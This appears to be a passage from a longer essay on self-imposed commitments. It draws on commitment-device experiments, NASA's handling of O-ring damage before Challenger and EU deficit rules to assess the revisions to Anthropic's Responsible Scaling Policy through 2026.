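### Giving someone else the power to punish

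The economist Thomas Schelling described drug addicts who write letters confessing their addiction and leave them in trust, where they can't tear them up. If an addict relapses, her letter goes to the person she most fears will find out. A 2001 draft of Ariely and Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* cites this case and defines effective binding as an arrangement in which a lapse automatically triggers a penalty. The data behind the paper later proved false, but the definition doesn't depend on them.

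Schelling had argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up the ability to retreat, because the other side then has to give way. People can therefore make commitments to influence others as much as to bind their later selves. A lab that publicly promises restraint may mainly want to reassure a government or persuade rivals to hold back too.

The philosopher Jon Elster made Odysseus the standard example of rational self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), and thought that societies could bind themselves similarly through constitutions. He largely withdrew that comparison in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). People who write a constitution are mostly binding others, such as their opponents and later generations. A group that does try to bind itself can often undo the commitment, because there is hardly anyone outside a society to enforce it.

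Both points apply to a lab's safety policy. The managers who write it are partly binding their successors, and the board that adopts it can later vote to repeal it. But a company, unlike a society, has plenty of outsiders who could enforce a penalty against it, including courts, lenders, customers and governments. Economists have tested whether students, savers and smokers accept such penalties, and whether the penalties help.

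### Deadlines that people set for themselves

For more than twenty years, the best-known evidence came from two experiments by Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002). In one, 99 professionals on a university course had to write three short papers. One class was given evenly spaced deadlines, while students in the other chose their own, and both lost 1% of the grade for each day a paper was late. In the other, 60 students proofread three texts over three weeks, earning 10 cents for each error they found and losing $1 for each day they were late. Ariely and Wertenbroch concluded that people willingly set themselves deadlines with penalties for lateness, and that these help, though less than evenly spaced deadlines imposed by someone else.

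The journal retracted the article on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026) had found that 18 of the 20 proofreaders with a single final deadline made exactly the same number of corrections in each text as another proofreader. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, they showed that someone had altered 13 of the course grades, 12 of them in the direction that supported the article's argument. Wertenbroch, who says he never had the data, accepts that much or all of the data is false. Ariely has said that the data cannot be trusted and that he is not sure how this happened. Neither experiment should now count as evidence that self-imposed deadlines work or that people want them.

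*Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2025) repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 participants and doubled the payments and penalties. About nine in ten of those who could set themselves binding deadlines did so. The deadlines had no detectable effect on how many errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned. Many participants never submitted some or all of the texts, whatever deadlines they had.

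In an earlier, harsher test, the same economists paid students to alphabetize long lists of words (Bisin and Hyndman 2020, *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*). One group of 81 had a week to finish one list for $20, and another of 197 had two weeks to finish three lists for $15 each. A student who missed a deadline got nothing for that list. Some students could set themselves earlier deadlines. Of these, 31% of those with one list did so, as did 33% to 62% of those with three lists for their first list, depending on the session.

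The deadlines did not help. Students given three lists and no intermediate deadlines finished 47.0% of the lists, compared with 40.6% for those whose deadlines were set by the experimenters and 36.8% for those who could set their own. Students tended to start close to the deadline, make a mistake and have no time to find it. Of those who gave up on the first list, 92% never attempted the second. Students had not foreseen this. At the start, they put their chances of finishing all three lists at between 83% and 90%.

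Some of the students may not have needed the deadlines. Bisin and Hyndman used survey answers to identify students likely to overvalue the present. These students put off the work when there was one list but kept pace with the others when there were three. This fits the idea that people control themselves better when they see a choice as one of a series, although survey answers are an indirect measure of who overvalues the present.

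A third experiment, by Burger and colleagues (2011), had a similar result. According to Hyndman and Bisin, the researchers paid students $95 to log 75 hours of studying over five weeks. More than 60% of the students who had only the final target succeeded, compared with about 40% of those who also had to meet weekly targets.

These experiments apply only partly to AI labs. A deadline is meant to make people do tedious work sooner, whereas a scaling limit is meant to stop them from doing something attractive. The experiments are more relevant to safety work that a lab promises to complete before a release. If a team misses its first milestone and becomes discouraged, intermediate deadlines could leave that work less complete than a single final deadline would.

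### Savings that a bank locks up

Locked savings have a better record. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a rural bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered 710 of them an account that locked their money until a date they chose or until they had saved an amount they chose. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so the lock was its only attraction. Of the 710 clients, 202 (28%) opened one.

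After a year, the savings of clients assigned to receive the offer had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than those of a control group, a gain equal to about 81% of their initial balances. The evidence for this average gain is weak, because it was significant only at the 10% level and the researchers could not distinguish it from the result for a third group, whom the bank had only visited and encouraged to save. There is firmer evidence that the offer raised the share of clients whose savings grew, a measure less sensitive to a few large savers. That share was about 10 percentage points higher than in the control group and about 6 points higher than in the encouragement group.

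The lock stopped withdrawals but didn't require clients to add money, and half the accounts never held more than the opening deposit. Clients who did save seem to have liked the arrangement. By the end of the year, 110 accounts had reached their chosen date, and the owners of 109 left the money in place.

The account also had an escape clause. A client could withdraw early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area if she brought a hospital bill, a death certificate or a paper from a local official. Nobody used the clause in the first six months. Clients could not write these documents themselves, so the exception stayed narrow without anyone having to judge their motives. A client who had chosen a target amount could get round the lock by borrowing the missing sum for five minutes and then withdrawing everything, but Ashraf and colleagues found no sign that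 anybody did.

### Money that smokers can lose

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a stronger commitment. Smokers could pay money into a savings account for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed, and otherwise it went to charity. Only 11% of the smokers offered the account signed up. As a group, the smokers offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group, and the difference remained in surprise tests at twelve months.

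If the whole effect came from the people who signed, their chance of passing rose by about 27 percentage points, a large gain. The overall effect was small because nearly nine in ten people refused to sign. Giné and colleagues disclose that two of them had ties to a company offering commitment contracts online, Karlan as its president and Zinman as a member of its advisory board.

Across the experiments, fewer people accepted a commitment when it could cost them more. Most of the proofreaders accepted a fine of $2 a day, while few smokers would risk their own savings. The tasks and the people also differed, so the size of the possible loss may not explain the difference. Wertenbroch distinguishes wanting a commitment from benefiting from one. He thinks the evidence that people want commitments is fairly strong, but accepts that his own article no longer supports the claim that deadlines work.

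People who accept a commitment also often differ from those who refuse. In the Philippines, women whose survey answers showed a preference reversal were more likely to open a locked account, while clients who already saved regularly were less likely to. Bisin and Hyndman found that students who set deadlines rated themselves less conscientious. A commitment that helps the people who choose it may therefore do little for everyone else, and could hurt people who had good reasons to refuse it.

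### How a weak penalty can be worse than none

Volunteers can also choose commitments that fail. Anett John (2020), in *When Commitment Fails*, studied savers in the Philippines who signed up for a product that committed them to regular payments. Some chose penalties too weak to keep them paying, and so lost money. Bisin and Hyndman sum up the explanation as partial naivety. People who foresee only some of their future weakness are more likely to choose a weak commitment and later default on it.

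In the earlier example, the agent values 100 units one period later at 50, so it takes 60 units now unless the penalty for doing so is larger than 10. Now suppose that the agent, planning in advance, expects to be a little more patient than it will be, with k = 0.8 instead of 1. It predicts that it will value waiting at 55.6, so a penalty of 5 looks sufficient because it would reduce the early reward to 55. When the time comes, the agent values waiting at only 50 and takes the early reward, so the penalty leaves it worse off, with 55 units instead of 60.

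Delay weakens a penalty further. If the penalty comes one period after the agent gives in, the agent discounts it by half, so it has to exceed 20. A lab that breaks a promise may lose public trust or face a lawsuit, but these consequences usually come well after the revenue from the release. They would need to be much larger than an immediate fine to have the same effect on impatient managers.

### When it pays to keep an option open

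Even a penalty strong enough to work has a drawback, because the future may turn out differently than expected. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of being able to wait and see. Hyndman and Bisin (2021), in *Procrastination, Self-Imposed Deadlines and Other Commitment Devices*, model a person who has to finish a task while the effort it requires rises and falls unpredictably. The best plan is to wait until the effort drops below a certain level. A person who discounts the future at a constant rate never wants an earlier deadline, because it only removes chances to do the work when it takes less effort. Someone who overvalues the present may want one if the protection against needless delay is worth more than the lost chances.

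In the same example, the early reward is worth 10 units five periods ahead and the later one 14.3. Suppose circumstances sometimes change so that waiting would bring only 50 units, worth 7.1 from that distance. An agent with no commitment always takes the early reward. Making an unbreakable commitment to wait gains it 4.3 units if nothing changes and loses it 2.9 if something does, so the commitment is worthwhile if the chance of a change is below 60%. If a change would leave nothing to wait for, the loss rises to 10 units and the chance must be below 30%.

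A penalty of the right size does better than an unbreakable commitment. With an immediate penalty of 12, taking the early reward is worth 48. Waiting is ordinarily worth 50, so the agent waits. If circumstances change and waiting is worth only 25, the agent accepts the penalty and takes the early reward. Valued from five periods ahead, the loss is then 2 units, compared with 2.9 under an unbreakable commitment. Nobody has to decide whether an excuse is genuine, because the penalty makes a false one unattractive.

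Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study a similar problem in which people learn their needs only after making a plan and may be tempted to overspend. They prove that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving, and they work out when that minimum is the only restriction needed. A lab could copy this by fixing a minimum set of safeguards that no new circumstance can lower and letting its managers decide what to add.

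### A company that can repeal its own penalty

The savers and smokers could not release themselves from their commitments. The bank held the savers' money, and the smokers got theirs back only if they passed a urine test. A lab with a voluntary policy can write the rule, judge whether it has complied and cancel the penalty before it takes effect. The size of the benefits in these experiments is therefore no basis for predicting what such a policy will achieve.

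Labs are probably reluctant to accept strong commitments too, and may be more reluctant than individuals. A lab that delays a release can lose customers to a competitor that made no promise, whereas a smoker who risks her savings does not fall behind other smokers. Labs that accept a commitment should also differ from those that refuse, as volunteers and refusers did in the experiments. A lab that accepts a harsh penalty may have expected to comply anyway, so its compliance would be weak evidence of how the same penalty would affect a lab that had refused it.

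John's savers lost money because they misjudged themselves. If a lab cancels a weak penalty before it applies, most of the loss falls on people who relied on the promise, such as employees who joined because of it or officials who saw less need for a law. A lab might also choose too small a penalty even if it fully understands its own weaknesses, because it would bear only part of the harm from a disaster, whereas a smoker bears most of the harm from smoking. The penalty that best serves the lab is therefore smaller than the one that would protect everyone else.

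The value of flexibility applies most easily to AI labs, because evidence about AI models changes quickly and a rule written two years earlier may address the wrong danger. Anthropic later made a similar argument for loosening its promise to pause. A lab's equivalent of the bank's hospital bill would be evidence from an outsider that circumstances had changed.

A lab that wants to keep the power to repeal its rule could at least make any repeal take effect only after a delay, as in the retirement scheme that requires a month's notice. In the example, a delay of more than half a period would make the agent decide while it still preferred to wait, so it would keep the rule. The delay would also give staff and governments time to object, though it would do much less to counter pressure from rivals.

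## Two organisations that bent their own limits: the space shuttle and European deficit rules

Most people in those experiments were deciding for themselves, but two large organisations left detailed records of how they treated their own limits over many years. NASA, the American space agency, accepted growing damage to one part of the space shuttle until Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The governments of the European Union promised to keep their deficits within 3% of GDP (a country's yearly output). They have often broken and rewritten that rule, yet it still seems to affect how much they borrow.

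### A seal that was never meant to burn

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. The second ring was a backup, and a leak past both could destroy the vehicle. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings. The original limit on damage was therefore zero, a clear bright line.

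A 1977 test showed that the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", but NASA kept it. The damage began on the shuttle's second flight.

| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring between two segments | Nobody raised it at the next flight's readiness review |
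| February 1984 | Gas burned one ring between segments and one at the nozzle | Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory, so NASA flew again |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, gas got past the first ring in two segment joints | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A nozzle ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup lost 0.032 | NASA placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |

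By 1984 NASA had moved its limit from no ring damage to any damage smaller than a calculated maximum, with a margin of about 5%. In April 1985 a nozzle ring lost nearly twice that maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, said that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle, it was suspect for the other joints too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, answered that a leak test at low pressure had missed a faulty ring and that a stronger test would catch the next one. But the stronger test blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure at the nozzle in two steps, the share of flights with ring problems there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%.

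The launch constraint also became weaker. A 1980 Marshall letter defined it as a problem that blocked launches until engineers had solved it or could show that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy told the Commission that a launch constraint meant the problem had to be addressed at each flight's review. Under his reading, the constraint required reviewers to discuss the problem but no longer stopped launches.

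In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although nobody had solved it. When the chairman asked the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why he had recommended this, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger flew, Marshall's system listed the problem as closed. Mulloy said this was a clerical error and that the constraint still applied. Either way, Challenger flew with no record of a constraint or a waiver.

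### The night before the launch

The forecast for the morning of 28 January was about 26°F. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by teleconference not to launch with the rings below 53°F, the lowest ring temperature on any earlier flight. Thiokol had measured how well the rubber sprang back when the joint opened. At 75°F the rubber lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

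Their limit was exact, but they had proposed it only when a launch was imminent. The Rogers Commission records that Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that NASA might have to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching.

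Lund later testified that his company had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That night it tried instead to prove that the motor would fail, and could not. Because the evidence was uncertain, the decision depended on which side had to prove its case.

The evidence was also stronger than it looked. The managers compared only the flights on which heat had affected the rings, which took place at both low and high temperatures. Including the undamaged flights would have made the pattern much clearer, because heat had affected the rings on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

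The weather in the booster recovery area breached a written launch criterion, so Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, late that night to say that rough seas might delay the recovery ships. He didn't mention the argument about the O-rings, which he considered settled at his own level, and no written criterion covered their temperature. The launch director, Gene Thomas, did not know about the argument either. He testified that if the criteria had included a limit of 53°F, NASA would not have launched below it. Thomas was speaking after the disaster, but the telephone call supports him, because even an advisory limit was enough to send a minor problem up the chain of command.

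### Whether the managers knew they were taking a risk

The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted rising risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". One of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared their decisions to Russian roulette. The Commission also found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

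Pressure to launch is an obvious explanation. NASA had promised cheap, routine access to space, which required frequent flights. In 1985 it projected 24 flights a year by 1990, although the Rogers Commission found that the nine flights in 1985 had already strained NASA's staff and equipment. In a passage reprinted in the agency's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the Commission wrote that the country's reliance on the shuttle had created "a relentless pressure on NASA to increase the flight rate".

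The sociologist Diane Vaughan also suspected at first that NASA had broken its own rules, and chose to study it for that reason, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. After reading the Commission's records in the National Archives, she concluded that the managers had followed NASA's procedures and that the cause was, in her words, "mistake, not misconduct". Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, describes how NASA accepted one anomaly, then more, until flying with damaged rings became routine. She calls this process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers could examine the rings only after a flight. Each time they found damage, they looked for its cause and made a change, and the next safe return seemed to confirm that the change had worked.

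If managers were simply giving in to pressure, they knew the danger and flew anyway, whereas Vaughan's explanation implies that the damage had become normal to them and they thought the shuttle was safe. Some testimony supports Vaughan. Michael Weeks, the NASA official who in 1983 waived the requirement for a dependable backup seal, remembered the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". Vaughan therefore rejects Feynman's comparison. "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", she writes in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

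But the engineers who knew the joint best never came to see the damage as normal. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his managers in writing that a failure could kill the crew. That October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on the stalled repair work with the word "HELP!" Allan McDonald represented Thiokol at the launch site and argued for a delay. According to Understanding Society's *O-rings and production pressure* (2019), his later memoir gives a somewhat different picture of the disaster from Vaughan's book.

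Both explanations can be partly true. Pressure gave managers a reason to prefer a reading of the data that let them fly, and a run of safe flights made that reading seem sensible. Vaughan herself includes production pressure among the causes, but her account is still needed to explain why so many people signed the papers without apparent unease.

It also describes a different failure from the one Ainslie found in drinkers and dieters. A drinker who breaks her rule knows it and trusts herself less afterwards, whereas NASA's managers grew more confident after each flight because they didn't think they had broken anything. They were closer to the self-torturer, who compares each setting only with the one before. NASA's tracking system encouraged this by following up only problems outside the range of earlier flights, so damage that had occurred before no longer counted as a problem. Penalties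 are a poor remedy for this erosion. Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* argues that deterrence fails once deviance has become normal, presumably because people who see no violation don't expect to be punished.

NASA largely repeated the pattern with Columbia, which broke up on 1 February 2003 after insulating foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck the shuttle on every mission, and the programme's manager explained, "We were comfortable with it." The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's management practices were as much a cause of the accident as the foam. Vaughan noted two differences. When she testified, she had seen no evidence that schedule pressure directly affected the decisions about Columbia. She also said that acceptance of the damage was more entrenched, because NASA had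 classed damaged heat tiles as a maintenance matter before the shuttle first flew.

Vaughan wrote a chapter of the Board's report, so the Board's agreement with her is not independent support. Both cases are famous because they ended in disaster, which makes normalisation look more inevitable than it is. The Board's investigators found that NASA had refused to accept other technical faults in the same period and had halted launches until it fixed them.

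### A number written into a treaty

NASA's own staff could reinterpret the limit on O-ring damage, but European governments wrote their deficit limit into a treaty. A protocol to the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 sets the reference value for deficits at 3% of GDP. The number has little theory behind it. Guy Abeille, a former French finance ministry official, has said that he and a colleague came up with it in 1981, when President Mitterrand wanted a simple rule for refusing his ministers' requests for money.

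The European Commission, the EU's executive, assesses each country and recommends what to do. The Council, made up of national finance ministers, then decides. A euro country that persistently ignores the Council's instructions can face a fine.

Germany had pressed for strict enforcement in the 1990s, but by 2003 both Germany and France were over the limit. That November the Commission recommended moving both countries a step closer to fines. Each could vote on the other's case but not its own. The recommendations did not win the necessary majority, and the ministers suspended the proceedings. The Commission sued, and in 2004 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the suspension, but it could not make the ministers vote for the next step.

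In 2005, after the ministers had declined to enforce the deficit limit, the governments widened its exceptions. Until then, a recession had normally excused a deficit only if the economy shrank by at least 2% in a year. Under the new rules, any year of negative growth could qualify, as could a long period of very slow growth.

After the debt crisis that began in Greece, the governments tried to make enforcement harder to block. From 2011, a fine proposed by the Commission would take effect unless a large majority of ministers voted against it. But in 2016, when Spain and Portugal had failed to correct their deficits, the Commission proposed fines of zero, and the ministers agreed. The new voting rule had moved the decision to the Commission, which was also reluctant to punish a government.

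The 2011 reform also added a general escape clause for severe downturns across the EU or the euro area. The EU activated it in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. The pandemic was easy to verify and finance ministers had not caused it, so it met the test that the Philippine bank applied when it asked for a hospital bill. Even so, the clause stayed active until the end of 2023. In 2025 the EU let governments use separate national clauses to spend more on defence. That condition is weaker because governments set their own defence spending, though the EU limited the extra spending to 1.5% of GDP and to four years.

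### Whether a limit that is often broken still restrains

A count of violations cannot show whether the rule works. A government that runs a deficit of 4% has broken the rule, but without the rule it might have run one of 6%.

Caselli and Wingender (2018), in *Bunching at 3 Percent*, tried to measure this for the International Monetary Fund. They estimated how deficits would have been distributed without the rule and compared this with what governments reported. More deficits than expected were close to 3%, while large deficits and surpluses were both rarer. The limit seems to have drawn careful governments towards 3% as well as careless ones. A lab's capability threshold could have the same double effect.

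Some of the clustering may come from bookkeeping. Suppose a government borrows 4% of GDP and records a quarter of it as an investment in a state-owned company. Its reported deficit is 3% of GDP, but its debt has grown by 4% of GDP. Von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What Do Deficits Tell Us about Debt?*, compared EU countries' deficits with the growth of their debts and found that governments had used such adjustments to hide part of their deficits after the rules came in. Some reported figures were also wrong. In 2004, Greece revised its 2003 deficit from 1.7% of GDP to 4.6%.

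Research on fiscal limits elsewhere supports the same conclusion, with a similar caution. Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter (2018) combined the results of 30 studies in *Do Fiscal Rules Constrain Fiscal Policy?* and found that governments with fiscal rules tend to run smaller deficits. The evidence is weaker in studies that account for the possibility that thrifty governments are more likely to adopt rules. Locked savings accounts present the same difficulty, since the people who volunteered for them may already have been more inclined to save.

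The deficit rule probably restrains governments, though by less than the reported figures suggest. If the limit did not matter to them, they would have little reason to disguise their borrowing.

### Where each limit gave way

The four questions asked about every rule at the start help explain why the deficit limit kept some force while the limit on O-ring damage disappeared.

Outsiders could see when France and Germany had crossed the 3% deficit limit, and the suspension led to a public quarrel and a lawsuit. Publicity did not make the finance ministers enforce their rule, but they had to defend what they had done. At NASA, by contrast, neither Aldrich nor his own superior knew that Mulloy had imposed a constraint, or that he had waived it six times.

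In both organisations, the people who could relax the limit had reasons to do so. Mulloy imposed the constraint, waived it and was responsible for having the boosters ready to fly. The finance ministers were judging colleagues whose votes they might later need. A group of AI labs that policed one another could have the same problem, since each would know it might be the next to ask for leniency.

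Breaking either limit was much easier than keeping it. A waiver had no immediate consequences for NASA, while grounding the shuttle for a redesign would have disrupted years of promised flights. Governments that broke the deficit limit could be fined, but the cases of Spain and Portugal gave them good reason to doubt that they would be.

The two cases differ most clearly in how one exception affected the next. NASA made each damaged ring part of the standard for judging later rings, so after a few years it had no earlier limit to return to. European governments changed the exceptions, deadlines and voting rules but kept the 3% deficit limit, so a government that had overshot could still aim for the same number, and many did. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a lab does less lasting harm by openly breaking a fixed threshold than by redefining the threshold to fit its latest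 model.

Neither case matches an AI lab closely. NASA recovered nearly all its boosters and could measure the burned O-rings to a thousandth of an inch. A lab may get no evidence of a near miss, because someone could steal its model or use it to plan an attack without leaving a trace. The lab could therefore build a record of apparent successes as misleading as NASA's, without the physical warnings that alarmed Boisjoly and Ebeling.

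Unlike a lab's voluntary policy, the deficit rule has outside judges. Eurostat (the EU's statistical office) checks the figures, the Commission assesses them, and governments can end up in court. Governments can also repay excess borrowing over many years, while some of the harm from an AI model could be permanent.

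## Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal

For 29 months, Anthropic left its promise to hold back dangerous models in place but changed the rules around it, much as European governments did with their 3% deficit limit through every reform. In February 2026, it openly withdrew the promise itself, before it had to choose between pausing and breaking the promise.

### A promise with its hardest part left blank

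Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes that first policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Because the commitment covered training as well as release, it implied that Anthropic would pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities.

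The policy was a series of if-then commitments under which a model that passed a capability threshold needed a stricter set of safeguards. Each set was a numbered AI Safety Level (ASL). In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet tell what safeguards such distant models would need. It also expected that it might not be able to achieve some of the later safeguards alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by then. The promise was therefore vaguest at the higher levels, where keeping it would be hardest and a pause was most likely.

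Anthropic could also rewrite the promise without anyone else's permission. Changes needed the approval of its board, which first consulted the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose each change. The company must publish the new version and log the differences, but may do so on the day the change takes effect. The trust cannot veto changes, and there is no waiting period in which staff or governments could object.

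### Small changes before the large one

Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the main changes.

| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full testing every six months instead of three; more freedom to choose the tests; a new threshold for models that speed up AI research; more outside advice | Mixed |
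| 2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold for help with state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No more promise to hold back whatever rivals do; new Risk Reports and published safety goals | Looser on pausing, tighter on disclosure |
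| 3.1, April 2026 | A statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause | Little change |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The trust can request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | A new definition of one weapons threshold | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A new definition of the AI research threshold; fewer staff see complete Risk Reports; Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Mixed |

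Before version 2.0, Anthropic reviewed its own practice for lapses, and it lists four on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late and replaced some tests without updating the policy. Some of its tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models appreciably less safe, and concluded that it needed better tracking and more flexibility.

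Publishing these lapses made them harder to forget, as Bénabou and Tirole's account of willpower recommends. NASA's managers, by contrast, had waived their launch constraint six times without their superiors knowing. But Anthropic also responded to a three-day delay by doubling the interval between tests, because teams working to a three-month schedule had less time to improve their methods. When a lab misses a limit and then moves it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the lab learned something or only made the limit easier to meet.

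Version 2.2 raises the same question. Anthropic argued that ASL-3 was meant for dangers that arise when many people can use a model without its safeguards. A jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past those safeguards, is more likely to cause this than theft by an employee. The argument may well be right, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect, and the stricter wording had placed little burden on it before then.

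### What version 3.0 removed

The earlier policy committed Anthropic to keeping its models' risk acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", as the company puts it in version 3.0. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks every leading lab should do. A table sets out both lists next to four capability thresholds, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the industry-wide list on its own.

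The two lists are similar at the lowest threshold, which covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic already had safeguards for this, promised to keep them at least as strong, and expected to meet its recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic's recommendations for AI labs and its own commitments differ most at the highest threshold, for models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams. It recommends that a lab show that even groups backed by leading states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to research new kinds of security, keep and analyse records of all its important development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the results. It could do all of this work and still have models that a foreign government could easily steal.

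### Goals that Anthropic grades itself

A new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, safeguards, policy work and the alignment of Anthropic's models. Anthropic calls them public goals rather than hard commitments, and promises to report openly on its progress. It may revise them, but it also promises to try not to lower a goal merely because it cannot reach it. Missing a goal does not oblige Anthropic to delay a model.

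Anthropic had met two of the goals by April 2026. One was to launch a set of ambitious security projects, which is much easier than completing them. Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves. A third, harder goal was to build a method of finding jailbreaks that would do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set this goal in February with only "moderate confidence" of meeting it by January 2027, and marked it complete on 6 October 2026 after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

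So a company can do difficult work to meet a goal even without a penalty for missing it. But Anthropic chose this goal, judged the result and had no commercial reason to avoid the work. A goal that required Anthropic to hold back a profitable model would be a better test of whether the Roadmap can replace the old promise.

### Risk Reports

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that it uses only internally. Each report must describe the dangers, the evidence about each model and the safeguards in place, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also cover missed Roadmap goals and any significant departures from the safeguards described in the previous report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the RSP.

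This comes close to the public log of exceptions that would help later managers remember past lapses. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to argue that a model was below a threshold or that its safeguards were good enough. Now it can acknowledge in a Risk Report that the risk is high and proceed anyway.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide whether to go ahead. If the decision relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This gives the trust a check on such decisions that it does not have on changes to the policy.

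Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a report on a "highly capable" model omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Since version 3.2, it must also obtain one whenever the trust asks. It can seek other reviews voluntarily, and METR has since examined part of one report. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to show complete reports to all staff with regular clearance. Version 3.4 changed this requirement to at least 200 employees. Anthropic said some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew.

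### When rivals' behaviour would still require a delay

Version 3.0 did not remove every promise to delay. Two remain, and both depend on competitors.

If Anthropic has built or is about to build a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The obligation ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic must match their protection, delaying if necessary. When a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises only to make a significant effort to catch up.

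Suppose two rivals are close behind Anthropic, one with strong safeguards and one with weak ones. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies, because Anthropic does not have a clear lead and not every competitor has strong safeguards. The pressure to loosen safeguards is also likely to be strongest in this situation.

The duty to delay also arises only when Anthropic has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell, and it may continue when the evidence is uncertain. Engineers faced a similar burden of proof the night before the Challenger launch, when they had to prove that the booster would fail and could not.

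The versions since then have kept these conditions. Version 3.1 added a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances, and in version 3.4 the company says it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This leaves the decision with the people the promise was supposed to restrain. The conditions may matter soon. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) reports that in November, Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expects from future models. That threshold defines a highly capable model. If such a model is imminent, whether Anthropic has to delay will depend mostly on what it knows about its rivals.

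### The case for a flexible policy

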